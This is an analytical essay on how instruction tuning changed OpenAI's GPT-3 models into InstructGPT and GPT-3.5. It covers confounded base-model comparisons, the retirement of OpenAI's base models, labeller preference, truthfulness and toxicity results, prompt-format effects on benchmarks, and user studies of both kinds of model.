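Another problem with comparing davinci to text-davinci-002 is that OpenAI changed the base model as well as the fine-tuning. OpenAI built text-davinci-001 on davinci, but it built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, the base model of what it later called the GPT-3.5 series. The training data for code-davinci-002 was newer than GPT-3's and included billions of lines of computer code. Ye and colleagues connect the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series with a dashed line in their family tree because OpenAI's documentation does not specify how the training of the two series differed.

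For any test score, the difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 is the sum of two parts:

text-davinci-002 − davinci = (text-davinci-002 − code-davinci-002) + (code-davinci-002 − davinci)

The first bracket is the effect of FeedME on the new base model, and the second is the effect of changing the base model, which is unrelated to instruction tuning. Someone who tests only davinci and text-davinci-002 measures only their sum and cannot tell how much each effect contributed.

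The two parts can have opposite signs. Ye and colleagues tested most of these models on laptop reviews, asking them to decide what the reviewer thinks of a particular feature. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base) | 93 | 97 |
| text-davinci-001 | 85 | 83 |
| text-davinci-002 | 86 | 85 |
| text-davinci-003 | 84 | 86 |

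Text-davinci-002 was built on a new base model, though the version numbers suggest only a slight improvement on text-davinci-001. On this task, it scores 7 points lower than its base model without examples and 12 points lower with three, so any improvement over davinci would have to come from the new base model.

Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 examples, and text-davinci-002 on the full set of 331. With samples of that size, the 7-point gap is barely larger than chance could produce, but the 12-point gap is much larger. The result also depends on the task, and text-davinci-002 did better than its base at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and at working out what a pronoun refers to.

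The two base models also differ a good deal from each other. Ye and colleagues usually ended their prompts with the word "Answer". When they removed it, davinci's share of usable answers fell sharply on most of the datasets they tried, as people tend to expect of a base model. But code-davinci-002, also a base model, was given no examples and still outscored every other model in the study, including the instruction-tuned ones, on three of the nine types of task.

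Comparing davinci with text-davinci-001, or code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002, gives a cleaner test of instruction tuning because the second model in each pair starts from the first. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is close to a test of FeedME against PPO, but it is less clean because OpenAI's index described the later model only as "an improvement on" the earlier one. OpenAI also noted in the index that it generally used the best data available at the time, so models with the same training method, such as text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, may have learned from different data. Those two also have different base models.

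For most of 2022, nobody outside OpenAI could have taken this into account. The name GPT-3.5 was not public until the index appeared, and the number 002 suggested an update to 001. Even afterwards, researchers used the series to track progress. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) compares text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 to gauge the rate of improvement over several years. This comparison is a fair measure of OpenAI's products, but it can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Questions about code are especially unsuitable for that purpose, because OpenAI had pretrained the base model for 002 and 003 on large amounts of code.

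### The retirement of OpenAI's base models

OpenAI withdrew its base models in three rounds, whose dates OpenAI lists on its deprecations page.

| Shutdown date | Base models | Base models offered as replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | code-davinci-002 | None |
| 4 January 2024 | ada, babbage, curie, davinci | babbage-002, davinci-002 |
| 28 September 2026 | babbage-002, davinci-002 | None |

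In the first round of shutdowns, OpenAI gave three days' notice before removing code-davinci-002 and its other Codex models, which it sold for writing code. OpenAI lists code-davinci-002 again among the retirements of January 2024, so some users probably kept access in between. For everyone else, text-davinci-002 remained available for nine months after its base model was shut down, and they could not run the cleaner comparison between the two during that time.

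By then most customers had moved to chat models. In March 2023 OpenAI had introduced a second interface, the Chat Completions API, which takes a list of messages instead of a single free-form text. In July OpenAI announced that the new interface already accounted for 97% of API use of its GPT models. The company preferred the structured format partly because it keeps the developer's instructions separate from users' text. This lowers the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that text. The separation doesn't help with a base model, which treats all its input as one document to continue.

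OpenAI therefore labelled the Completions API "legacy" and said it had no plans to publicly release new models on it. The decision also affected researchers, who use the probabilities of the tokens in a response to measure how confident a model is and how varied its outputs are. The chat interface did not return these probabilities at the time, and OpenAI said it was working to close this gap.

In January 2024, OpenAI changed the base model behind the name davinci, which it had not done in 2022. Programs that requested davinci began to receive text from davinci-002 without any change to their code. Users of text-davinci-003 and the other instruction-tuned models had to switch manually to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had trained in a similar way to text-davinci-003.

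The replacement base model, davinci-002, was a different model from the original GPT-3 davinci. Microsoft's *davinci-002* page for its cloud customers describes it as smaller and faster than its predecessors. It cost $2 per million tokens instead of $20, accepted about eight times as much text, and had training data up to September 2021. Rerunning an old davinci experiment after the change therefore meant testing a different model. Studies that needed an OpenAI base model had few other options. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* calls davinci-002 the last available model of its family without reinforcement learning.

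Access to davinci-002 then narrowed. In October 2024, OpenAI stopped letting customers fine-tune new versions of it. Microsoft's *Legacy models* gives 27 January 2025 as the model's retirement date on Azure. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from its own API a year later.

OpenAI went ahead with the shutdown of davinci-002 and babbage-002, the last base models in its API, on 28 September 2026. It closed gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the last model in the InstructGPT style, on the same day. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a community-run tracker, lists that end date for both base models, and Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported in early October that they were gone. By November, OpenAI no longer included either base model in its list of upcoming shutdowns.

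OpenAI set a later date, 23 October 2026, for customers who had fine-tuned their own versions of davinci-002. Some of them protested in the thread *Deprecation notice* on the company's developer forum. One urged OpenAI to keep the fine-tuned models because many people had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" adjusting them. Another expected to move to Mistral, Chinese models or open-source ones. In 2024 OpenAI had offered a base model in place of each GPT-3 base model, but this time it recommended gpt-5.4-mini, which is instruction-tuned.

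### Where base models are still available

People who want a base model now have to get one from a developer that publishes its models' weights, the parameters, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* used both for its English tests. The Allen Institute for AI also released both versions of Olmo 3 in 2025. Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek published base versions of some of their open models that year, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

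Open weights remove some of the obstacles that researchers faced in 2022. A developer that publishes both versions usually states which base model the instruction-tuned one came from, so researchers can compare the two without a change of base model affecting the results. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer also cannot withdraw it with three days' notice or replace it with another model under the same name. However, some developers release only the instruction-tuned version, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

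Recent base models are also poor substitutes for GPT-3, because their pretraining text may already contain many requests followed by answers. OpenAI never published davinci's weights and no longer offers the model on its API, so researchers can check claims about its behaviour only against outputs and measurements recorded before January 2024.

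## How much better were the outputs, and in whose judgement?

OpenAI's main evidence that InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 came from labellers who compared the two models' outputs. Ouyang and colleagues took the prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and ranked the outputs for each prompt. For borderline cases, OpenAI told them to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

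To put all the models on one scale, the researchers measured how often labellers preferred each model's output to that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. GPT-3 ranked lowest, GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt did better, and the models trained with PPO ranked highest. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO training made little difference to the labellers' preferences.

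### Preferences on customers' prompts

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 percentage points). Many of the prompts were bare instructions, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers also tested it with worked examples before each prompt. Two of them spent an hour each looking for the best examples, and they used the set that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. The examples nearly doubled GPT-3's share of wins, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points).

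Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the largest GPT-3. On these prompts, then, they judged that the extra training improved outputs more than making the model over a hundred times larger did.

The main test prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for early InstructGPT models. The researchers repeated the comparison on prompts customers had written for GPT-3. The results were much the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

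Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on reformatted test questions, one using about a million examples from the FLAN collection and the other about a million from T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time, plus or minus 4 points in both cases. For these customers' purposes, the FLAN and T0 versions did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt.

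### What the labellers could judge

The labellers who had produced the training data also judged the outputs, and they agreed with each other on which output was better 72.6% of the time.

Suppose that on every prompt one output is better, and that each labeller independently picks it with probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 72.6% gives a p of about 0.84. Even if InstructGPT's output had been better on every prompt, such labellers would have chosen it only about 84% of the time. The measured rate was 85%, so either InstructGPT was better on nearly every prompt, or the difference was clearer than in a typical comparison and the labellers agreed more often than usual. Random disagreement pulls a result towards 50%, so it cannot have produced the 85%.

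The preference for InstructGPT could have reflected a taste that all the labellers shared, especially since the model had been trained to please them. To check, the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the first group did, and preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group. InstructGPT had therefore not merely learned the habits of a few dozen individuals. But both groups came from the same two companies, so the check gives little evidence of what people with different backgrounds or standards would prefer.

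The labellers had not written the customers' prompts and could not see where the outputs would be used. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. A labeller can tell whether the story has a bear, a beach and a seal, but not whether the customer wanted it for a toddler or a parody. Labellers were also generally supposed to skip outputs they lacked the expertise to judge, so the results probably under-represent specialist questions, where a fluent wrong answer is hardest to spot.

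Jan Leike of OpenAI told VentureBeat that customers with access to InstructGPT already preferred it, and that it handled about half of the API's traffic before it became the default. This is useful evidence because the customers knew what they wanted and had a free choice, but it comes from the company selling the product, and customers may have chosen InstructGPT for reasons other than the quality of its outputs. VentureBeat also pointed out that OpenAI had not investigated how the labellers' biases might have affected the training and the evaluation.

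### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about each output. InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 did, and more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On tasks like summarising, where the output should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures combine models of all three sizes.

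The researchers tested general truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Human raters judged InstructGPT's answers both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. TruthfulQA includes some questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, but InstructGPT kept a clear lead on the others.

The size of the gain depends on the prompt. The researchers also had other language models grade the answers of the 175-billion-parameter models, with these results:

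| Prompt | GPT-3, true and informative | InstructGPT, true and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Six sample questions with answers | 25% | 69% |
| An instruction to be careful | 23% | 49% |
| Both | 24% | 32% |

The instruction was to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was certain. With both the examples and the instruction, 61% of InstructGPT's answers were true, but nearly half of those were uninformative.

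The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model was an exception, doing slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though labellers preferred its outputs to those of the largest GPT-3. People can evidently prefer a model's responses even when the model is no more reliable about facts.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models complete sentences, many with offensive openings, and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. When they asked for a polite and respectful completion, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The average toxicity score fell by less, from 0.233 to 0.196. Without that request, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.231 for GPT-3 and 0.234 for InstructGPT. When the researchers asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, scoring 0.400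 against 0.285. All three results are consistent with InstructGPT having become better at following instructions without becoming less likely to produce offensive text in general.

The tests for social bias showed no improvement. They use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, for example whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measure how evenly the model divides its probability between the two. The measure is entropy:

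H = −P₁ log₂ P₁ − P₂ log₂ P₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of the two sentences. An even split gives 1 bit, the maximum, and a split of 96 to 4 gives about 0.24. On CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 such pairs, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.410 and InstructGPT 0.413. When asked to be respectful, GPT-3 fell to 0.362 and InstructGPT to 0.243, which counts as more bias.

That last result is hard to interpret, because entropy doesn't measure which sentence the model favours. A model that always chose the stereotyped sentence would score 0, and so would one that always chose the sentence that goes against the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern and concluded only that a model told to be respectful seems more certain of its choices, stereotyped or not.

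### The alignment tax

The researchers mixed pretraining text into PPO to reduce the alignment tax, the loss on standard language tests. The size of this loss varied by test. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models on the four tests where the researchers noted losses. "PPO" is the model trained without the added pretraining text, and "PPO-ptx" is InstructGPT, trained with it.

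| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or comparing) | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
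| | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With examples in the prompt, adding pretraining text recovered all of the loss on SQuAD 2.0 and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. PPO-ptx scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and on some tests outside the table. On RTE, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage, it scored 76.5% with examples, against 61.4% for GPT-3.

The repair was weakest on DROP without examples, where it recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost. The scoring may partly explain this. DROP and SQuAD use F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference is "25 to 44". A model that answers "People aged 25 to 44 came second" is right and includes all three reference words, but they make up only three of its seven words, so its F1 is 2 × (3/7 × 1)/(3/7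 + 1), or 0.6. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already lowered the DROP score without examples to 15.8, but with examples the SFT model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3. This pattern would be expected if fine-tuning had changed the form of the answers more than the ability to find them.

Longer training brought back some of the loss in benchmark performance. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, still mixing in the pretraining text, its scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below them.

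OpenAI said in its announcement that it cared about these losses because developers are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes models worse at tasks people need. It also said it had not had to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities. That is roughly true of the tests with examples, but InstructGPT lost 12 points on DROP and nearly 5 on translation when tested without them.

### Two outside comparisons

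In late 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a much broader test of the models that customers could use. They ran 30 models from 12 organisations through 42 kinds of test, generally with the same five-example prompts for each model. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first for accuracy across the 16 core tests. It also came first for robustness, measured by adding typing errors and similar changes, and for fairness, measured by changing such things as the dialect of the text. On TruthfulQA it scored 62.0%, compared with 36.2% for the next model.

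Anthropic's instruction-tuned model, with 52 billion parameters, ranked in the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness, although a competing base model from Microsoft and Nvidia was about ten times its size. Liang and colleagues took the success of Anthropic's model and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was also instruction-tuned, as a sign that instruction tuning brings broad benefits.

The case is weaker for text-davinci-002 than it looks, because OpenAI had also given that model a new base, code-davinci-002. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, code-davinci-002 scored 52.1% and text-davinci-002 scored 35.0%. No other model scored above 16%, so text-davinci-002 was at least 19 points ahead of the original davinci. The new base added at least 36 points, and instruction tuning then lowered the score by 17.

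Higher accuracy did not always mean less bias. On BBQ, which tests for social bias in question answering, text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model by a wide margin, at 89.5%. But when a question did not contain enough information to answer it, text-davinci-002 and the next two most accurate models were the only ones whose answers leaned towards common social prejudices.

Ye and colleagues attributed code-davinci-002's strong results partly to an alignment tax in the models built on it. They concluded that RLHF makes responses more human-like without directly improving performance on tests like theirs. Their own results on SQuAD 1.1, an earlier version of SQuAD, suggest that scores depend heavily on the prompt. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three prompts and includes the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo.

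| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base) | 84 | 87 |
| text-davinci-001 | 73 | 85 |
| text-davinci-002 | 79 | 83 |
| text-davinci-003 | 67 | 90 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 55 | 81 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base model ranks first and the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, ranks last, 29 points behind. With three examples, the gap shrinks to 6 points and text-davinci-003 moves from fourth place to first. Ye and colleagues explain that gpt-3.5-turbo tends to reply in full sentences, which often contain the right answer but score badly, and that the examples teach it to give only the word or phrase. The base model's exact rank is uncertain because it was tested on just 100 questions. Text-davinci-003 answered thousands, so sampling error can't explain its 23-point rise.

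Examples can also help base models produce answers that a program can grade. On several tests of labelling the words in a sentence, davinci gave almost no usable answers without examples and many more when given three.

### How prompt format decides the result

A model's score can depend heavily on how the same questions are presented. Liang and colleagues tested OPT, a 175-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on HellaSwag in two ways. In one, they put each possible ending after the passage in a separate prompt and took the ending to which the model assigned the highest probability. OPT scored 79.1%, among the best results. In the other, they gave the model five worked examples, then listed all the endings as in a multiple-choice exam and had it answer with a letter. OPT scored 30.2%, when guessing would give 25%. The first method tests what pretraining teaches, which is to predict what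 text is likely to come next. The second also requires the model to match its prediction to the right letter.

A more recent study reports large wins for base models. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models ranged from 600 million to a trillion parameters. Each model had 20 attempts at a problem, and the researchers counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Here are four of the pairs on GSM8K, with scores in per cent:

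| Model | Base, no examples | Instruction-tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Instruction-tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

On this evidence, instruction tuning lowered Llama 3 70B's score without examples by almost 33 points. But among the instruction-tuned models tested without examples, the smallest, with 600 million parameters, scored 17 points higher than Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Kimi K2 gained 28 points with eight worked examples of school arithmetic. So it is much more likely that the large models gave answers in the wrong form than that they could not do the arithmetic.

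The instruction-tuned models also had to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format, while the base models could write anything, and a small helper model picked out the first answer it found in their text.

The two kinds of model also made their 20 attempts under different conditions. For each base model, the researchers started every attempt with a different first token, so the attempts could take different routes. They sampled the instruction-tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which raises each token's probability to the 20th power. A token that was twice as likely as its rival becomes about a million times as likely, so most of the 20 attempts will be nearly identical. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, but little more than a 10% chance if the attempts are nearly identical. Munjal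 and colleagues wanted to see whether base models could compete when given a stronger sampling method, and they left a test using the same method for both kinds of model to later work.

Their results on other benchmarks are mixed. On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, six of the eight base models outscored their instruction-tuned versions with no examples in the prompt, while Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 did better after instruction tuning. At least one of the base scores looks like an error, because the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of seven categories. On Math-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another. For Kimi K2, changing the grader changed which version scored higher. The graders treated some details differently, such as two ways of typesetting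 the same fraction.

The researchers also report that instruction-tuned models did much worse on a version of Math-500 with altered problems. Kimi K2's score, for example, fell from 94.2% to 76.3%. The researchers list no base-model scores for these problems, so the result gives no reason to think base models' scores would have fallen less.

Despite these objections, the study still shows that large base models can solve most school-level problems, and that an instruction-tuned model's lead can depend on the prompt and the grader. But it is poor evidence that instruction tuning makes large models worse at mathematics.

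### Whether base models should take reasoning tests at all

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that such comparisons have a deeper flaw. A test of reasoning treats each output as an attempt at the right answer, but a base model is trained to produce a likely continuation. Textbooks include wrong answers to show students common mistakes, so a base model might continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. A program that reads only the first letter would record a reasoning error. When a base model fails, nobody can tell whether it reasoned badly or was not doing the task, a problem Chan and colleagues call the instruction-following confound.

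They also argue that a base model can be right by accident. In their example, "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," the valid conclusion is "Sam made dinner." A model could produce this without logic by picking the name that has appeared only once and repeating the words that followed it. Earlier research had found mechanisms for both steps inside language models. If the second sentence is changed to "Sam made dinner", the same procedure gives "Ann had lunch", which does not follow because Sam might have made dinner anyway.

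Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of each type. Most models completed most prompts of each type with the sentence this procedure predicts, whether or not that sentence was valid. The exceptions mostly produced garbled versions of the same sentence, for instance by mixing up lunch and dinner.

The experiment shows that a correct conclusion in this format is weak evidence of reasoning. It does not show that instruction tuning solves the problem, because the researchers tested no instruction-tuned models. They accept that developers now blur the line between the two kinds of model by putting many questions with correct answers into pretraining data. But they argue that pretraining data still includes faulty reasoning, whereas developers select post-training data for correct responses.

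Few-shot prompts are the usual remedy, but Chan and colleagues consider them imperfect because the model may copy superficial features of the examples, such as their layout or how often each answer occurs. They accept that developers can use base models' test scores to track progress during training. But a rise in score after post-training reflects both any improvement in reasoning and a greater tendency to answer the question.

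The confound affects low scores more than high ones. A base model that ignores a word problem will almost never produce the right number, so failing to attempt the task can explain why GPT-3 did badly on a benchmark but not why code-davinci-002 solved 52% of GSM8K. Copying a phrase from the question is enough in the Ann and Sam example, but it would rarely answer a problem with several steps of arithmetic. If a base model beats an instruction-tuned model on such a test, that is therefore better evidence that it has the ability than a loss would be that it lacks it, provided that the instruction-tuned model had the same number of real attempts and did not lose marks for the form of its answers.

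## What changed for the people using the models?

To get baby names from GPT-3, a customer might type the heading "Baby name ideas for a boy:", then "1. Alfred", "2. Theo" and a bare "3." for the model to continue. Ouyang and colleagues made up this prompt to resemble real ones. The customer has to think of two names first, and those influence the rest of the list. With InstructGPT, the customer could just ask for ten boys' names.

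### Writing a prompt for GPT-3

GPT-3's users had to write the start of a document and stop where the answer would come next. One sample prompt for rewording a sentence ends with the label "Alternate phrasing:" and an opening quotation mark, so the most likely next text is the reworded sentence rather than a comment on it.

Users also had to decide where the output should end. Nothing in the baby-name prompt would make GPT-3 stop at ten names, so it might continue to forty. Users could set a maximum number of tokens or choose a stop sequence, which is a string of characters that ends the output when GPT-3 generates it. In the sample prompt for classifying tweets, "===" follows each worked example and could serve as the stop sequence. Without a stop sequence, GPT-3 would probably classify the tweet it was given, then invent another tweet and classify that too.

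Here are three tasks written for each kind of model. The GPT-3 prompts follow samples in the paper, and the instructions are made-up equivalents.

| Task | Prompt for GPT-3 | Prompt for an instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest names | "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." | "Suggest ten names for a baby boy." |
| Correct grammar | A faulty sentence labelled "Original:", its correction labelled "Standard American English:", then a new faulty sentence and the second label again | "Correct the grammar of this sentence:" and the sentence |
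| Classify a tweet | "This is a tweet sentiment classifier.", several tweets with their sentiments, then the new tweet and "Sentiment:" | "Is this tweet positive, negative or neutral?" and the tweet |

OpenAI's own researchers had to do this work to test GPT-3 fairly. The few-shot prompt in their comparison with InstructGPT came from a contest between two of them, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted two prefixes (blocks of text to put before every instruction), and one of Almeida's won.

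Few customers knew GPT-3 as well as Lowe and Almeida did, and none had OpenAI's reward model to choose the best prefix. But a prefix that has to suit every request can't be tailored to a particular task. A customer with a single task could write a prompt just for that task and might get better results from GPT-3, but would have to write a new prompt for the next task.

### What customers asked for

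Customers had rarely sent instructions to GPT-3, but they typed many into the Playground for the early InstructGPT models. Labellers sorted these prompts by use. The table also gives the median prompt length for each category.

| Use | Share of prompts | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generation (writing a story, advert or other new text) | 45.6% | 52 |
| Open questions | 12.4% | 18 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 |
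| Chat | 8.4% | 240 |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 |
| Summarising | 4.2% | 284 |
| Classification | 3.5% | 124 |
| Other | 3.5% | 72 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% | 166 |
| Extracting information | 1.9% | 149 |

Half of the open questions were no more than 18 tokens long, too short to include worked examples. Prompts for summaries were longer mainly because they included the text to summarise.

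The table shows what people wanted from a model that follows instructions, but not how that had changed, because Ouyang and colleagues didn't publish the same breakdown for GPT-3. The table also leaves out the prompts that customers' own software sent to the API.

Some users kept writing the start of a text for the model to continue. Labellers marked about 15% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as having this "continuation style". The sample prompts for both models include the same chatbot opening, which introduces an assistant that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". Some people had been giving GPT-3 plain instructions all along, such as "Name some rare gems".

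### People at work with both kinds of model

The labellers who compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 saw only finished outputs, so their preferences do not show how much effort users needed to get them. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, measured this by having crowd workers use the models for five tasks, recording 1,015 sessions. They mainly compared davinci with text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had built on it. They also tested Jumbo, a base model from AI21 Labs, and the much smaller text-babbage-001.

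The table shows how helpful people found each model, as an average rating out of 5. For conversation, it shows how willing they were to talk to the model again.

| Task | People | Did the software add examples to the prompt? | davinci | text-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | 342 | No | 3.52 | 4.60 |
| Crossword | 350 | No | 1.92 | 3.14 |
| Conversation | 189 | Yes | 3.80 | 4.09 |
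| Editing summaries | 39 | Yes | 3.80 | 4.20 |
| Writing metaphors | 32 | Yes | 4.17 | 4.21 |

In the quiz and the crossword, the models received exactly what the person typed, and the instruction-tuned model led by more than a point. In the other tasks, the researchers' software put worked examples before the person's text, and the lead was 0.4 points or less. This suggests that much of the benefit of instruction tuning was that users no longer had to build the prompt themselves, though the tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't proof.

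In the quiz, each person answered half of the questions with a model's help. People using text-davinci-001 got 69% of these right, with an average of 1.78 queries per question, while those using davinci got 48% right, with an average of 2.66. Several users worked out for themselves how to prompt a base model. One davinci user found that "cancer is caused by..." worked better than "what causes cancer?", and a Jumbo user also got better results from unfinished sentences than from questions.

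Text-davinci-001 also needed some technique. One person found that answer choices helped when placed after the question but not before it. Another learned to check answers by asking the same question in several ways. With all four models, people phrased fewer of their prompts as questions later in the session.

### When better scores did not mean a better experience

Lee and colleagues also ran the models on the quiz questions without a person. On nutrition, text-babbage-001 scored lowest alone, but people using it tied with those using text-davinci-001 for the best result. On US foreign policy, davinci scored highest alone and Jumbo lowest, but people did better with Jumbo than with davinci. The researchers suggest people may have used the models to look up relevant facts instead of asking for the answer. Most of the results did not show such reversals, and the quizzes drew on only six questions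 per subject.

People rated text-davinci-001 the most helpful model on all five crosswords, but they got significantly more letters right with it on only one. On another puzzle, people did worse with either instruction-tuned model. The researchers suspect that fluent, confident errors misled them. For example, text-babbage-001 named the United States as the winner of the 2018 World Cup, which France won. People rated this model's replies as much more fluent than davinci's (3.14 against 2.26 out of 5) but got fewer letters right with it (47% against 55%, a difference that could be due to chance).

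When people entered short crossword clues as keywords instead of questions, the models sometimes produced sexual or otherwise offensive text, perhaps because bare keywords resemble video captions and social media comments. The researchers counted 12 toxic outputs from davinci and 3 from text-davinci-001.

Outside judges found 89% of text-babbage-001's summaries consistent with the source, against 65% of text-davinci-001's. But the users who edited the summaries made the most changes to text-babbage-001's and the fewest to text-davinci-001's. Text-babbage-001, the smaller model, copied much longer passages from the source, which keeps a summary accurate but may leave more to rewrite.

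The base model, davinci, did best at metaphors. People accepted 71% of its suggestions and finished a sentence in about 36 seconds, compared with 51% and 44 seconds for text-davinci-001. Outside judges also rated the sentences written with davinci more highly, 88% to 78%, but there were too few participants for this difference to be statistically significant. The software offered five suggestions at a time, so a more varied set may have been more useful.

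In conversation, people found 92% of davinci's replies specific to what they had said, compared with 83% for text-davinci-001. In five sampled replies to "I have a cat", text-davinci-001 asked for the cat's name every time. Davinci asked what kind of cat it was and invited the user to say more, but one of its replies was "This sentence is false." People rated text-davinci-001 higher on most other qualities, but said that equally few replies from each model made them want to stop talking.

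### New faults

When GPT-3 responded to a request by writing more requests, a user could see the failure at once. InstructGPT's mistakes looked more like answers. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated a reply that there was no clear answer, followed by several possible answers. One, attributed to some experts, was that eating a sock helps the brain out of its meditative state. The reply ended by leaving the reason up to each individual.

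The reply hedges about *why* people should eat socks but accepts that they should. The researchers suspect that the model saw too few questions with false premises in training. For the final evaluations, OpenAI did tell labellers how to judge replies to such questions. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the reply should state that she did not, instead of calling the matter unclear. But labellers can teach a model to correct false premises only if enough of the training prompts contain them. Accepting a question's false premise is related to sycophancy.

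Hedging could also obscure an easy answer, as it did with the cannonball and the pumpkin. The researchers also noticed that InstructGPT did worse when an instruction combined several conditions, such as asking for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and that it often replied in English to instructions in other languages. They thought that collecting difficult prompts for training could greatly reduce the hedging and the acceptance of false premises.

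### Public tests of "GPT-3"

By 2022, "GPT-3" could mean either kind of model, which confused a public argument about whether its mistakes were permanent. In August 2020, Marcus and Davis published a list of GPT-3's failures at everyday reasoning. They must have tested a base model, because OpenAI had not yet released an instruction-tuned one. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on OpenAI's latest language model and scored it 4.5 out of 6. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, he called it a "bigger" version of GPT-3 and argued that larger models would keep fixing such errors.

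Gary Marcus replied a day later in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, where he identified the current version as InstructGPT. OpenAI's latest general-purpose model at the time was text-davinci-002, so Alexander was probably comparing a base model with that instruction-tuned one, which also had a newer base. The largest InstructGPT model in OpenAI's paper was no bigger than GPT-3, so Alexander's result is weak evidence that size made the difference.

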